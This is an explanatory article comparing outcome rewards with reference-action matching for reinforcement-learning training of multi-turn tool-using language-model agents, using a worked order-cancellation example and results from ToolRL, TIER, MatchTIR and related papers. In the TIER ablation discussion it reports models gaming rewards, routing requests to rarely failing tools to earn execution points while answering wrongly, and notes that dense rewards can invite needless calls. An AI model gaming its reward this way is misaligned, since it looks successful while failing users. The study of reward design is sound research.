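# Rewarding Task Success or Agreement with Reference Actions When Training Multi-Turn Language-Model Agents

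## How agents are trained, and the two kinds of reward

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads a request, then repeatedly writes a command (a database query, a click, a line of code to run) and reads the result until it stops. Companies use such agents to answer customer-service messages, operate phones and websites, and repair software. Each output that acts on the environment or the user is a turn. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that typical runs take 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-repair set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

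Developers often start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they record a person or a stronger model doing the task and train the model to give the exact recorded text a higher probability. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

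An agent's reward can depend on whether it completes the task or on how closely its actions match recorded reference actions. Rewarding the result had great success in mathematics. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, rewarded a model for correct final answers in a required format without constraining its reasoning, and its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A mathematics answer is a single output, whereas an agent acts dozens of times in an environment that changes as it acts. Developers also often have recordings from the fine-tuning stage, which makes it tempting to reward agents for matching them.

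### One task, three attempts

A customer of an online shop gives an email address and asks to cancel order 4412, which they placed by mistake. This example resembles the retail part of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent can reach the shop's database only through tools. Under the benchmark's rules, reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), the agent may cancel a pending order once the customer has confirmed the order number and a reason, either "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake".

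Suppose the developers have a recording of a clerk doing this in three calls: find the customer by email, open order 4412, cancel order 4412. This recording is the reference trajectory. An agent can also do the task in two calls, by opening order 4412, checking the buyer's email address in the order record against the message, and cancelling the order. In a third attempt, the agent makes the same first two calls as the clerk but then cancels order 4421, which the customer still wants.

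| Attempt | Calls | Task completed | Matches, position by position | Matches, in any position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference path | find customer, open 4412, cancel 4412 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Shortcut | open 4412, cancel 4412 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Wrong order | find customer, open 4412, cancel 4421 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

A reward for completing the task ranks the attempts as the customer would. A reward for resembling the reference actions scores the wrong cancellation well above the valid shortcut if it compares calls position by position, because the shortcut's calls are one position off from the start. If it ignores position, the two attempts score the same.

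The reward in the completion column requires a success check, a program that decides whether the agent did the task. *τ-bench* passes the agent only if the final database is identical to a target database and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), who build such checks at PayPal, stress in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* that comparing final states treats all correct paths equally.

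An outcome check can still use reference actions. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluator in *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*, produces the target end state by replaying the reference actions on a fresh copy of the database. An agent may reach that state by any route. For some tasks, the evaluator also requires particular database-changing calls with the correct arguments, so some outcome checks include a little action matching.

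### The two rewards in symbols

The notation here follows Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, with small changes. Write x for the task, oₜ for what the agent reads just before turn t, and aₜ for the action it takes. The history at turn t is everything so far:

hₜ = (x, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule π that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, π(aₜ | hₜ). Running it from the first turn to the last produces a rollout, τ. The outcome reward is a function of the whole rollout:

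R(τ) = 1 if the success check passes, and 0 otherwise

For the action-matching reward, let bₜ be the action in the reference trajectory at turn t. In its strictest form,

m(hₜ, aₜ) = 1 if aₜ = bₜ, and 0 otherwise

and the trainer either uses each turn's score separately or averages the scores over the rollout. Softer versions give part of the point for a partly correct action.

The two rewards also tend to go with different ways of producing histories. An outcome reward normally requires online training, in which the model acts in a working environment and its actions affect what it sees next. It requires no recordings. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a task, its correct answer and a reliable scoring function are enough. Action matching can run offline. The trainer takes a history from the recording, asks the model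 for the next action only, scores it, and moves to another recorded history. No database has to run, which saves a great deal of money. But if the model chooses the shortcut, it loses the point at turn 1, and the history it sees at turn 2 already includes the customer lookup it would have skipped, so training never covers the situation that follows the shortcut.

### From a reward to a change in the model

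The aim of training is to raise J, the average reward over the policy's own rollouts. The standard tool is the policy gradient. With ∇ for the direction in which a small change of the weights raises a quantity fastest, and E for an average over rollouts,

∇J = E( R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) )

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make the action at turn t more likely. Training consists of sampling some rollouts, computing the direction that makes each rollout's actions more likely, and moving the weights in that direction in proportion to the reward. The formula doesn't require a mathematical model of the shop's database, because the environment's contribution to a rollout's probability doesn't depend on the weights and so drops out of the gradient.

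Without correction, this estimate is very noisy. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) explains the usual fix, subtracting a baseline from the reward. Any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one and an equal push on every action therefore cancels out. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an attempt did than expected.

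Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which most of the work on agents now uses in some form, does without it. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

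If two of eight attempts at cancelling the order succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each success gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can raise or lower the probability of an output, and often adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

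These figures depend on conventions, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54. Mishra and colleagues leave out the standard deviation, which gives +0.75 and −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation matters most at the extremes, where it raises a single success in eight to +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as extra weight on tasks that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and reports a proposal to drop the division for that reason. But dropping it also reduces the weight on a rare success on a hard task, which may be the most useful sample in the batch. That sample is also the least reliable, because the noise in the successful half of the update shrinks only as the number of successes grows, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial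 Self-Play* (2026) shows. With the division, a lone success therefore gets a large push based on one sample.

If the three attempts from the table form one group, the reference path and the shortcut each get +0.71 under the outcome reward, and the wrong cancellation gets −1.41. Under position-by-position matching, the reference path gets +1.07, the shortcut gets −1.34, and the wrong cancellation gets +0.27, so the update makes cancelling the wrong order more likely.

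### Why final rewards are sparse

On this showing nobody would choose action matching. The case for it rests on how seldom an outcome reward arrives.

Suppose a task has six necessary steps and the policy gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. If it gets each step right only 50% of the time, that probability falls to 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Real errors are not independent, and agents sometimes recover from them, but success still tends to fall as tasks get longer. Chuang and colleagues found that an untrained 30-billion-parameter model completed 74.75% of service conversations lasting one or two exchanges and 42.75% of those lasting five or more.

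Under GRPO, a low success rate can waste most rollouts. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. At a 2% success rate, the chance of this is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so eight full rollouts of many turns each usually produce no update. A group in which every attempt succeeds also produces no update, but in that case the policy has little left to learn from the task.

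Two recent experiments show how common the problem is. Fan and colleagues trained an agent to handle *τ²-bench* tasks by voice, where one misheard digit in an order number makes the whole attempt fail. With groups of four and an outcome reward alone, 84% of groups produced no update. Hou and colleagues sorted 3,200 software-repair training tasks by difficulty for an 8-billion-parameter model. The model solved 99.4% of the 342 easy tasks and at most 0.5% of the other 2,858, so at the start of training almost every group would have been all successes or all failures. Plain GRPO made some progress because failed tasks occasionally yield a success, but after training the model solved only 8.1% of the tasks it had initially failed.

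Action matching avoids this problem because it rewards individual steps. For the policy with a 50% chance of getting each of six steps right, an outcome reward leaves about 88% of groups of eight attempts with no success. If the reward is instead the number of matching steps, all eight attempts get the same score in about one group in 9,000. This comparison assumes, for simplicity, that each step has a single right action, the recorded one.

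A dense reward can also be computed without a reference trajectory. Fan and colleagues added 0.1 to the outcome reward for every tool call that ran successfully and subtracted 0.1 for every call that failed. Four failed attempts that would all have scored 0 might now score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The share of groups without an update fell from 84% to 0.4%. After training with this reward, the agent's success rate on a separately built voice benchmark rose from 24% to 53%. They do not report a result on that benchmark for training with the outcome reward alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the denser reward.

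It also shows a risk of dense rewards, since ten needless lookups that run without error would earn as much as finishing the task. The trained agent did not pad its runs this way (its average fell from 26 turns to 24), but the reward does not prevent it. A reward that varies within the group guarantees an update, but it does not guarantee that the update makes the agent more likely to finish tasks. Most of the dispute over the two rewards is about whether it does.

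Developers fine-tune on recordings first partly because starting from a better policy helps with sparsity. But *RC-GRPO* (2026), a study of multi-turn tool calling, describes how strong fine-tuning can make a policy so uniform that all its attempts at a task come out alike. The attempts then earn the same reward, and the advantages vanish again.

### Which turn deserves the credit

A second weakness of an outcome reward, which remains even when successes are plentiful, is that a single reward covers everything the agent did. Mishra and colleagues prove that under GRPO with only a final reward, every position in a rollout receives the same advantage. In the attempt that cancelled order 4421, the customer lookup was right, opening order 4412 was right, and one number in the last call was wrong, but all three calls get an advantage of −1.41. If another attempt had opened four irrelevant orders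 before cancelling the right one, those four calls would have been rewarded too. Working out how much each turn contributed to the result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as rollouts get longer. Zhang gives the example of a single wrong tool call at turn 3 that leads to dozens of correct later actions receiving the same penalty.

Training still works because the errors average out. Opening the right order comes before success more often than before failure, so over many attempts training reinforces it more than it discourages it. The number of attempts needed grows with the number of turns that receive the same reward despite having little effect on it.

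Mishra and colleagues make the stronger claim that GRPO is biased on multi-turn tasks that also give rewards along the way. GRPO compares an attempt's total reward with the expected total at the start, so turn ten gets credit for whatever turns one to nine earned. This misestimates what turn ten contributed, and the error grows for later turns. But rewards earned before turn ten do not depend on the action taken at turn ten. By the paper's own argument about baselines, they therefore add noise to the gradient without changing its average, and more rollouts can reduce that noise.

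Action matching scores each turn separately, so it needs no additional method to assign credit. In the wrong-order attempt, the first two calls earn their points and the last, where the mistake is, earns none. In the shortcut attempt, however, action matching marks correct turns as errors. Several methods instead try to derive turn-level credit from the final reward by dividing it among the turns that led to it.

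### How exact matching relates to imitation

Strict action matching on recorded histories is close to supervised fine-tuning, as two lines of algebra show, even though the model samples an action and receives a reward as in reinforcement learning.

Fix a recorded history h, with reference action b. The policy samples an action a and earns 1 if a = b. Its expected reward is the sum, over all possible actions, of each action's probability times its reward. Every term is zero except the one for b, so

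expected reward = π(b | h)

Now take the gradient. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, and therefore

∇π(b | h) = π(b | h) · ∇ log π(b | h)

Supervised fine-tuning raises log π(b | h), and its gradient is the last factor, ∇ log π(b | h). The two methods therefore push the weights in the same direction at that history, but the reward-based update is, on average, multiplied by the probability the model already gives to the reference action. When that probability is 90%, the two updates are almost the same. When it is 1%, the reward-based update is on average a hundredth as strong, because the model rarely samples the reference action and so is rarely rewarded for it, whereas fine-tuning supplies that action every time.

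Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derived the same relation starting from fine-tuning. They rewrote the fine-tuning gradient as a policy gradient with an exact-match reward and a weight of one over the probability, as *GFT* (2026) also does. They consider the weight a flaw because it produces very large updates on text to which the model assigns low probability, and they cancel it by multiplying the loss on each token by that token's probability. By the algebra above, this turns fine-tuning into training with an exact-match reward on each token. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after fine-tuning with the weight cancelled. The weight can therefore matter a good deal, at least for written solutions to mathematics problems, which involve no interaction with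 an environment.

The relation holds at recorded histories, and the history still comes from a recording when the agent samples its own action. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that, in fine-tuning generally, on-policy actions do not imply on-policy trajectories. If a clerk never cancels the wrong order, the recordings don't show how to correct that mistake. Every training step starts from a correct history, so training does not reveal the errors that build up when the agent runs alone. Li and colleagues call this exposure bias.

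NVIDIA's *PivotRL* (2026) tested this directly, with results close to what the algebra predicts. The researchers had a 30-billion-parameter model sample the next action at randomly chosen turns in recorded service conversations, and rewarded it only for exactly copying the recorded action. Its score on *τ²-bench* rose from 44.35 to 57.34, compared with 58.44 for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The exact-match reward also did no better than fine-tuning at preserving the model's abilities outside the training task, which is usually an advantage of reinforcement learning.

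Trainers rarely use the bare form, and their changes to it weaken the equivalence. For example, they may let the model reason before it acts. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to reproduce any recorded reasoning word for word. A matching reward depends only on the action, so it reinforces any reasoning that leads to the recorded call, even reasoning that isn't in the recording.

Group normalization changes the size of the update. If p is the probability of the reference action, dividing by the standard deviation turns the weight p into √(p / (1 − p)) for a large group. At p = 1% the weight is about 0.1 instead of 0.01, so unlikely reference actions count ten times as much as under the bare reward, though still far less than under fine-tuning. With small groups the signal becomes sparse again, because eight samples at p = 1% all miss the reference action 92% of the time. *PivotRL* found that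 71% of randomly sampled turns, on *τ²-bench* and a software-repair benchmark together, produced no update because every sample passed or every sample failed. A reward at every turn can therefore produce updates at only a minority of turns.

Partial credit ends the equivalence, because actions other than the recorded one now earn some reward. It can also help a run that would otherwise learn nothing. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), a reward for exactly matching the right answer to a question stayed at zero for several hundred training steps. A reward for word overlap instead averaged 0.23 by step 5, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Even a spread that small is enough to learn from, because group normalization scales it up into advantages of ordinary size.

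The trained agent's performance depends on which inexact matches to the reference action earn credit. In *PivotRL*, rewarding any locally acceptable action, instead of only exact copies of the reference action, raised the *τ²-bench* score from 57.34 to 59.68. Training only on turns with mixed results raised it further, to 63.81. A cruder scorer might give a third of a point each for the right tool, the right order number and the right reason. An agent that cancelled order 4421, the wrong order, would then still earn two thirds of a point for getting the tool and the reason right.

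## Function calling: rewards as chains of calls grow longer

In function calling, a language model answers a request by naming a tool and giving a value for each of its parameters, and a program then runs the call. A scorer can compare the model's call with a recorded one piece by piece, which makes function calling a natural place to try partial credit. Scoring gets harder when a task needs several calls and later ones use the results of earlier ones.

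### The ToolRL reward

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, designed a partial-credit reward that several later papers use as their baseline. They trained offline on single steps from recorded runs, and a step may contain one call or several. The reward has four parts:

- Format: 1 if the response has the required fields in the right order, otherwise 0.
- Tool names: the number of different names that the model's calls and the reference calls share, divided by the number of different names in the two together.
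- Parameter names: the same ratio, worked out for each reference call and added up.
- Parameter values: one point for every reference parameter to which the model gave the same value.

The scorer pairs the model's calls with the reference calls in whatever way gives the most points, so the order of the calls doesn't matter. The most a response can earn for names and values is 1, plus 1 for each reference call, plus 1 for each reference parameter. The full reward is

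R = format + 6 · (points / maximum points) − 3

and runs from −3 to 4. Here it is for three calls from the shop example, each in the correct format:

| Reference call | Model's call | Tool name | Parameter names | Values | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancel order (4412, "ordered by mistake") | the same | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 4.0 |
| cancel order (4412, "ordered by mistake") | cancel order (4421, "ordered by mistake") | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2.5 |
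| find customer (email address) | open order (4412) | 0 | 0 | 0 of 1 | −2.0 |

The call in the last row starts the valid shortcut but earns only the format point, while cancelling the wrong order earns 2.5. GRPO compares only attempts at the same step, so it never compares these two calls directly. But if three of four attempts at the opening step look up the customer and one opens the order, the shortcut gets an advantage of −1.73 and each lookup gets +0.58, so training steers the model away from a correct path. At the cancelling step, cancelling the wrong order, 4421, gets a negative advantage only if other attempts score higher. If the other three call an unrelated tool, it gets +1.73.

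In practice, the reward worked well on short tasks. Qian and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 4,000 examples and tested the model on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark. The model's score rose from 41.97% to 58.38%, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same examples lowered it to 36.53%. They also tested the model with a search tool on questions graded only by the final answer. It scored 72.0%, against 69.6% before training and 30.4% after supervised fine-tuning. So the model could still choose its own path after being rewarded for matches, though it used fewer than two searches per question on average.

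The case for partial credit rests on an ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for matching every call in a step exactly, its BFCL score fell from 46.20% to 36.72%. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters fell from 44.10% to 35.95%, while a Qwen model of the same size lost less than two points. Much of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss came from requests that no available tool can serve, which it recognized with 12.24% accuracy, down from 56.44%. Partial credit brought no visible improvement on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where all three models scored below 6% with either reward. The Qwen 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better there with exact matching (5.62% against 3.75%).

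### DepthBench: three rewards on chains of up to six calls

*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards on tasks of increasing length. Its benchmark, DepthBench, has 163 executable tools and 1,710 requests, each needing between zero and six calls. To report the weather at the destination of someone's next flight, for example, a model must retrieve the flight, take the destination from it and look up the weather there. The model writes the whole chain in one response, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet, and a program runs it. Each attempt is therefore a single turn, and the model plans every call without seeing any results.

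They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Alibaba model, with each of three rewards, keeping the optimizer, settings and number of attempts the same. The first was an outcome reward that depended on a valid format and the right final answer. The second was ToolRL's, and the third was their own, TIER. None of the tools in the test tasks appeared in training. The table below gives approximate task counts calculated from the published percentages. It also includes the untrained model with three worked examples in its prompt.

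| Calls needed | Test tasks (approx.) | Outcome reward | ToolRL | TIER | Untrained, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 98.04% | 92.16% | 98.04% | 88.24% |
| 1 | 480 | 94.38% | 90.00% | 99.38% | 85.25% |
| 2 | 95 | 1.25% | 14.74% | 97.89% | 72.12% |
| 3 | 75 | 3.33% | 17.33% | 100.00% | 59.55% |
| 4 | 45 | 0.00% | 24.44% | 93.33% | 69.57% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 90.00% | 57.50% |
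| 6 | 10 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 90.00% | 50.25% |
| All | 766 | 66.15% | 67.49% | 98.57% | 79.56% |

The overall scores make the two weaker rewards look stronger than they are on longer chains, because about 70% of the test tasks need one call or none. On tasks that need at least two calls, the model trained with the outcome reward solved under 2%, the one trained with ToolRL about 16%, and the one trained with TIER about 97%. The zero scores at five and six calls come from about ten tasks each. A model with a true success rate of 10% would still fail all twenty about 12% of the time, so the results do not distinguish a success rate of zero from a very low one.

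TIER uses no reference trajectory. It needs a description of each tool's parameters, tools that run, and the expected answer. A response can earn ten points, which the trainer scales to a range of 0 to 1:

| What the program checks | Points |
|---|---|
| The response is readable as a list of calls | 1 |
| All tool names exist, and parameters and data types fit the tools' descriptions | 3 |
| Every call runs without an error | 1 |
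| The final answer is correct | 5 |

A response that the program cannot read scores zero. Of the three points for names, parameters and types, a response loses a quarter of a point for each wrong parameter or type, and all three for naming a tool that doesn't exist. Execution is scored all or nothing, on the argument that one failed call ruins every later call that depends on it. In the shop example, if we use the success check in place of the final answer, the reference path and the shortcut both score 1 and the wrong cancellation scores 0.5.

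That 0.5 explains why the answer needs so much weight. Kulkarni and colleagues report that with lower weights the model learned to write valid chains that ran but gave wrong answers, and that training then stalled. Suppose one of eight attempts is correct, four run but give a wrong answer, and three are unreadable. With five points for the answer, GRPO gives the correct attempt an advantage of +1.89 and each of the four wrong ones +0.38, or 1.51 in total. With only one point for the answer, the correct attempt would get +1.08 and the four wrong ones +0.69 each, or 2.76 in total, so most of the positive advantage would go to wrong answers.

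Removing either of the middle components eliminated nearly all of the gain on chains. Without the execution point, overall accuracy was 71.28%. Without the points for names, parameters and types, it was 63.58%, lower than with the outcome reward alone, and accuracy on single calls fell from 94.38% to 87.29%. The training logs showed that this happened because the model had learned to send most requests to a few tools that rarely fail, which earned the execution point but produced wrong answers. The choice of training algorithm mattered much less. The main runs used a version of GRPO that normalizes over the whole batch. With the full reward, standard GRPO reached 97.17% and DAPO, another variant, reached 93.21%.

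### Did penalties for valid alternatives cause the collapse?

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the outcome reward's failure to sparsity. They argue that ToolRL failed because it penalizes valid chains that differ from the reference, and longer tasks allow more such chains.

An example from their appendix shows the penalty. To list Japanese restaurants in San Diego rated above 4.2, a model can find the city's restaurants, then filter them by cuisine and rating in either order. If the reference filters by cuisine first, a model that filters by rating first still gets every tool, parameter name and search term right. But its placeholders differ, because each filter takes its input from a different earlier call than in the reference. ToolRL's formula gives it 7 of 9 points and a reward of 2.67. A chain that follows the reference order but sets the rating to 4.0 gets 8 of 9 points and a reward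 of 3.33, even though it returns the wrong restaurants.

So a wrong chain can get a higher reward than a right one. It's much less clear that this caused the collapse, and several of the paper's results suggest it didn't.

On tasks with two calls, the ToolRL reward doesn't penalize valid reordering. If one call uses the result of the other, only one order works, and if the calls are independent, ToolRL's pairing ignores their order and both versions get full marks. Yet the ToolRL model failed 85% of these tasks. It could still have lost points in training for choosing a different but equally good tool. It is unknown how often that was possible, because neither the main text nor the appendices give the number of tasks with several valid solutions. They also don't describe how the ToolRL reward was adapted to chains. The ToolRL model's accuracy rose from 14.74% at two calls to 24.44% at four,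 although the number of alternatives should grow over that range.

The ablation is stronger evidence. With the execution point removed, TIER still contains no reference trajectory, so it cannot penalize an alternative path. The resulting model scored 14.74%, 20.00% and 22.22% on tasks with two, three and four calls, and 0% on longer ones. The ToolRL model, whose reward does penalize alternative paths, failed in almost the same pattern, scoring 14.74%, 17.33%, 24.44% and 0%.

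A simpler explanation is that the model rarely or never wrote a correct chain during training. Without examples in its prompt, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0% on every task that needs two or more calls. With three examples it solved about two thirds of them, so it could plan the calls and mainly needed to be shown the answer format. The system prompt printed in the appendix may have made this worse, because it allows the model to send a single call and wait for the result. A model that does this on a chained task fails when the evaluation accepts only one response. The paper does not report how often this happened.

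The learning curves also fit this explanation. Under standard GRPO with the full TIER reward, the average reward stayed at about 0.72 to 0.75 from step 100 to step 350, then rose sharply after step 400. The plateau is close to the average a model would get by solving the short tasks, for a reward of 1 each, and giving wrong but executable answers on most of the chains, for 0.5 each. The later rise suggests that the model had begun to find correct chains and be rewarded for them.

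Still, all three rewards started from the same untrained model, and only TIER got past this stage, so the reward must have made a difference. TIER gives points for valid parameters and successful execution, so a nearly correct chain scores higher than a broken one even when no attempt in the group gives the right answer. But it does not favor a chain over a single call when both run and both give the wrong answer. A direct test would train with each reward from a model that already writes chains, either after a little fine-tuning or with the three examples left in the prompt. If ToolRL then reached 90%, that would suggest the starting point had caused its earlier failure, whereas continued failure on tasks with several valid solutions would point to the penalty. Kulkarni and colleagues do not report such a run.

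The ToolRL model trained on DepthBench scored 0.38% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, against 33.38% for the untrained model. It recognized only 0.81% of the BFCL requests that no tool could serve, although it handled 92.16% of the equivalent DepthBench tasks. ToolRL's scores did not collapse this way in *MatchTIR* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same Qwen3-8B on other data. On four sets of multi-turn BFCL tasks, the untrained model averaged 41.4%, training with an outcome reward gave 42.3%, and training with ToolRL's scoring applied to whole rollouts gave 42.1%. Applying that scoring to single steps, as in ToolRL's original design, gave 34.3%. The lower single-step result fits the exposure bias that comes with training on recorded histories.

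DepthBench is therefore good evidence that an outcome reward with credit for valid, working calls can train a model to write long chains without any reference trajectory, but it is weak evidence about why ToolRL failed.

TIER's approach also depends on tools that run. Two public datasets came without working tools, so Kulkarni and colleagues fell back on action matching to train on them. Each call returned its own arguments and counted as correct if its required parameters matched the recorded ones. The resulting models scored 24.12% and 21.22% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with 33.38% for the untrained model and 39.12% for the model trained on DepthBench. Kulkarni and colleagues blame the data, because recorded calls in one set contradict the tools' descriptions and the other set has too few examples per tool. The experiment can't separate the effect of those faults from that of the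 changed reward. The paper also acknowledges that TIER assumes trial runs are cheap, repeatable and safe, an assumption that fails for a tool that cancels real orders.

### Looser ways of matching

Several groups have instead kept the reference trajectory and relaxed the comparison.

ToolRL's published formula can reward correct arguments in a call to the wrong tool. Suppose the reference cancels order 4412, but the model calls a tool for returning goods with the same order number and reason. The call loses only the point for the tool name and scores 2.5. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for arguments unless the tool name is right. A call to the right tool scores 0.4, plus 0.3 if all the parameter names are right and another 0.3 if all the values are right too. This flaw may not be in every version of ToolRL, however. *ToolSample* (2025) restates the reward so that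 parameter names count only when the tool name is correct, and under that version the call to the returns tool scores −2.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same 4,000 examples with each of three rewards. The model scored 59.62% on BFCL with their reward, 57.73% with ToolRL's and 53.91% with an all-or-nothing reward. The two-point gain over ToolRL isn't necessarily due to withholding argument credit, because the new reward also uses different weights and gives no credit for a partly correct set of parameters. The full method, which also chooses training examples near the limit of the model's current ability, reached 62.87%. Even with both changes, a valid call to a different tool still earns nothing, while cancelling order 4421 still earns 0.7.

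Another weakness is that extra calls can go unpenalized. If the reference opens order 4412 and the model opens five orders in one response, including that one, ToolRL's formula gives a full score because the best pairing includes the correct call and the extra calls add no new tool name. The reward in *MATCH* doesn't penalize unmatched calls either.

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, address this directly. A reward for the share of reference steps that a model covers, they point out, encourages it to make more calls, because each extra call is another chance of a match. They set a budget for each task, equal to the number of reference calls plus half as many again, rounded up. Going over it costs

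α · (calls made − budget) / budget

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, which leaves room for some legitimate exploration. The task with one reference call has a budget of two, so opening five orders would cost 1.5α. They also relax the rule on order. A step must come after the steps it depends on, but independent steps can come in any sequence.

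Their reward adds points for calls that run, for choosing tools that appear in the reference and for matching argument values. Removing either the flexible budget or the points for tool choice lowered the total score on three benchmarks by about nine points. Training was online, using live copies of 20 services, but most of the reward still comes from comparison with recorded calls. Training raised the scores of four models on *τ²-bench* by 3.5 to 6.8 points. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, one model gained 10.2 points and two others gained less than one point. An agent that takes a shorter route than the reference still loses credit for the steps it skipped. And since a call covers a step if it has the right parameter names, an agent that cancels order 4421 by mistake still gets credit for the cancellation step, and the error affects only the smaller bonus for matching values.

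To handle surplus calls, Qu and colleagues score every call in the rollout against every reference call, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Each reference call can earn reward only once, so repeating a successful call adds nothing. A turn's reward is the average over its calls, so padding a turn with extra calls lowers it. They also tried letting several attempts at the same reference call share its credit. Across three benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 39.92% with one-to-one pairing and 38.54% with shared credit, compared with 35.36% for ToolRL's scoring over whole rollouts and 34.92% for an outcome reward. Qu and colleagues suspect that shared credit rewards near misses that would fail if run. An explicit penalty for unmatched calls made the model more precise but slightly less successful, and they left it at zero.

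*MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025), which trains small models to use tools as a much larger model does, makes the loosest comparison with reference actions. The small model gets credit for using the same set of tools as the large model, regardless of the order, arguments or number of calls. It gets separate rewards for a correct final answer and for a run in which no call fails. An agent that solves the task with fewer or different tools still misses the credit for tool use, while one that uses the right tools on the wrong customer order gets that credit in full.

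The table below shows how the three attempts in the shop example rank under these designs. The figures cover the whole rollout and assume that a passed success check counts as a correct final answer. The row for Liu and colleagues leaves out their small format term, and the row for Choi and colleagues weights their three rewards equally.

| Reward | Reference path | Shortcut | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
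| Qian and colleagues, over the whole rollout | 4.00 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues, coverage of steps only | 1.00 | at most 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Choi and colleagues | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Qu and colleagues | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the top three rows, which contain no reward for completing the task, the wrong cancellation scores higher than the valid shortcut. Relaxing the comparison reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the shortcut does resemble the recording less. The shortcut ranks higher only when the total includes a reward for the result. Even then, training can still discourage the shortcut. In the row for Qu and colleagues, the group's average reward is 3.25, which gives the shortcut an advantage of −0.46, so training favors the path with the unnecessary lookup.

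The experiments agree that a reward for the result adds something to matching. On the test set that matches their training data, Qu and colleagues got 39.28% with both rewards, 36.96% with matching alone and 34.63% with the outcome alone. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics, BFCL and question answering with retrieval:

| Rewards used by Choi and colleagues | Mathematics | BFCL | Retrieval |
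|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 25.94% | 30.71% | 18.22% |
| Same set of tools, no failed calls | 24.63% | 26.91% | 14.02% |
| Correct answer, ToolRL-style matching, no failed calls | 26.82% | 30.47% | 18.19% |
| Correct answer, same set of tools, no failed calls | 27.95% | 31.52% | 21.08% |

Used alone, matching beat the outcome reward for Qu and colleagues but lost to it for Choi and colleagues. A likely reason is that *MatchTIR* checks the arguments of every call, whereas *MENTOR* checks only which tools a model used, which is a weak measure of whether it used them well. The last two rows of the table give the cleanest comparison of strict and loose matching because they differ in nothing else. Loose matching scored one to three points higher.

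*PACT* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the advantages from *MatchTIR* and adds a supervised fine-tuning loss on the expert's calls. An expert's call may be only one of several valid choices, so the weight of this loss shrinks as training goes on. The model also imitates less of the expert's reasoning over time. The trainer gives the model the expert's run when calculating some of the updates, but never while the model makes its own attempts.

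Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 25.91% untrained, 26.56% with ToolRL, 32.66% with *MatchTIR* and 35.80% with *PACT*. Fine-tuning on the expert runs before applying *MatchTIR* gave 32.55%, no better than *MatchTIR* alone, so the expert runs helped only when Du and colleagues used them during reinforcement learning. The fading loss reduces the pressure to copy the expert's calls exactly, but the matching inside the reward does not fade, so a valid shortcut still earns less than the expert's path at the end of training.

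## Phone and web agents trained on recorded demonstrations

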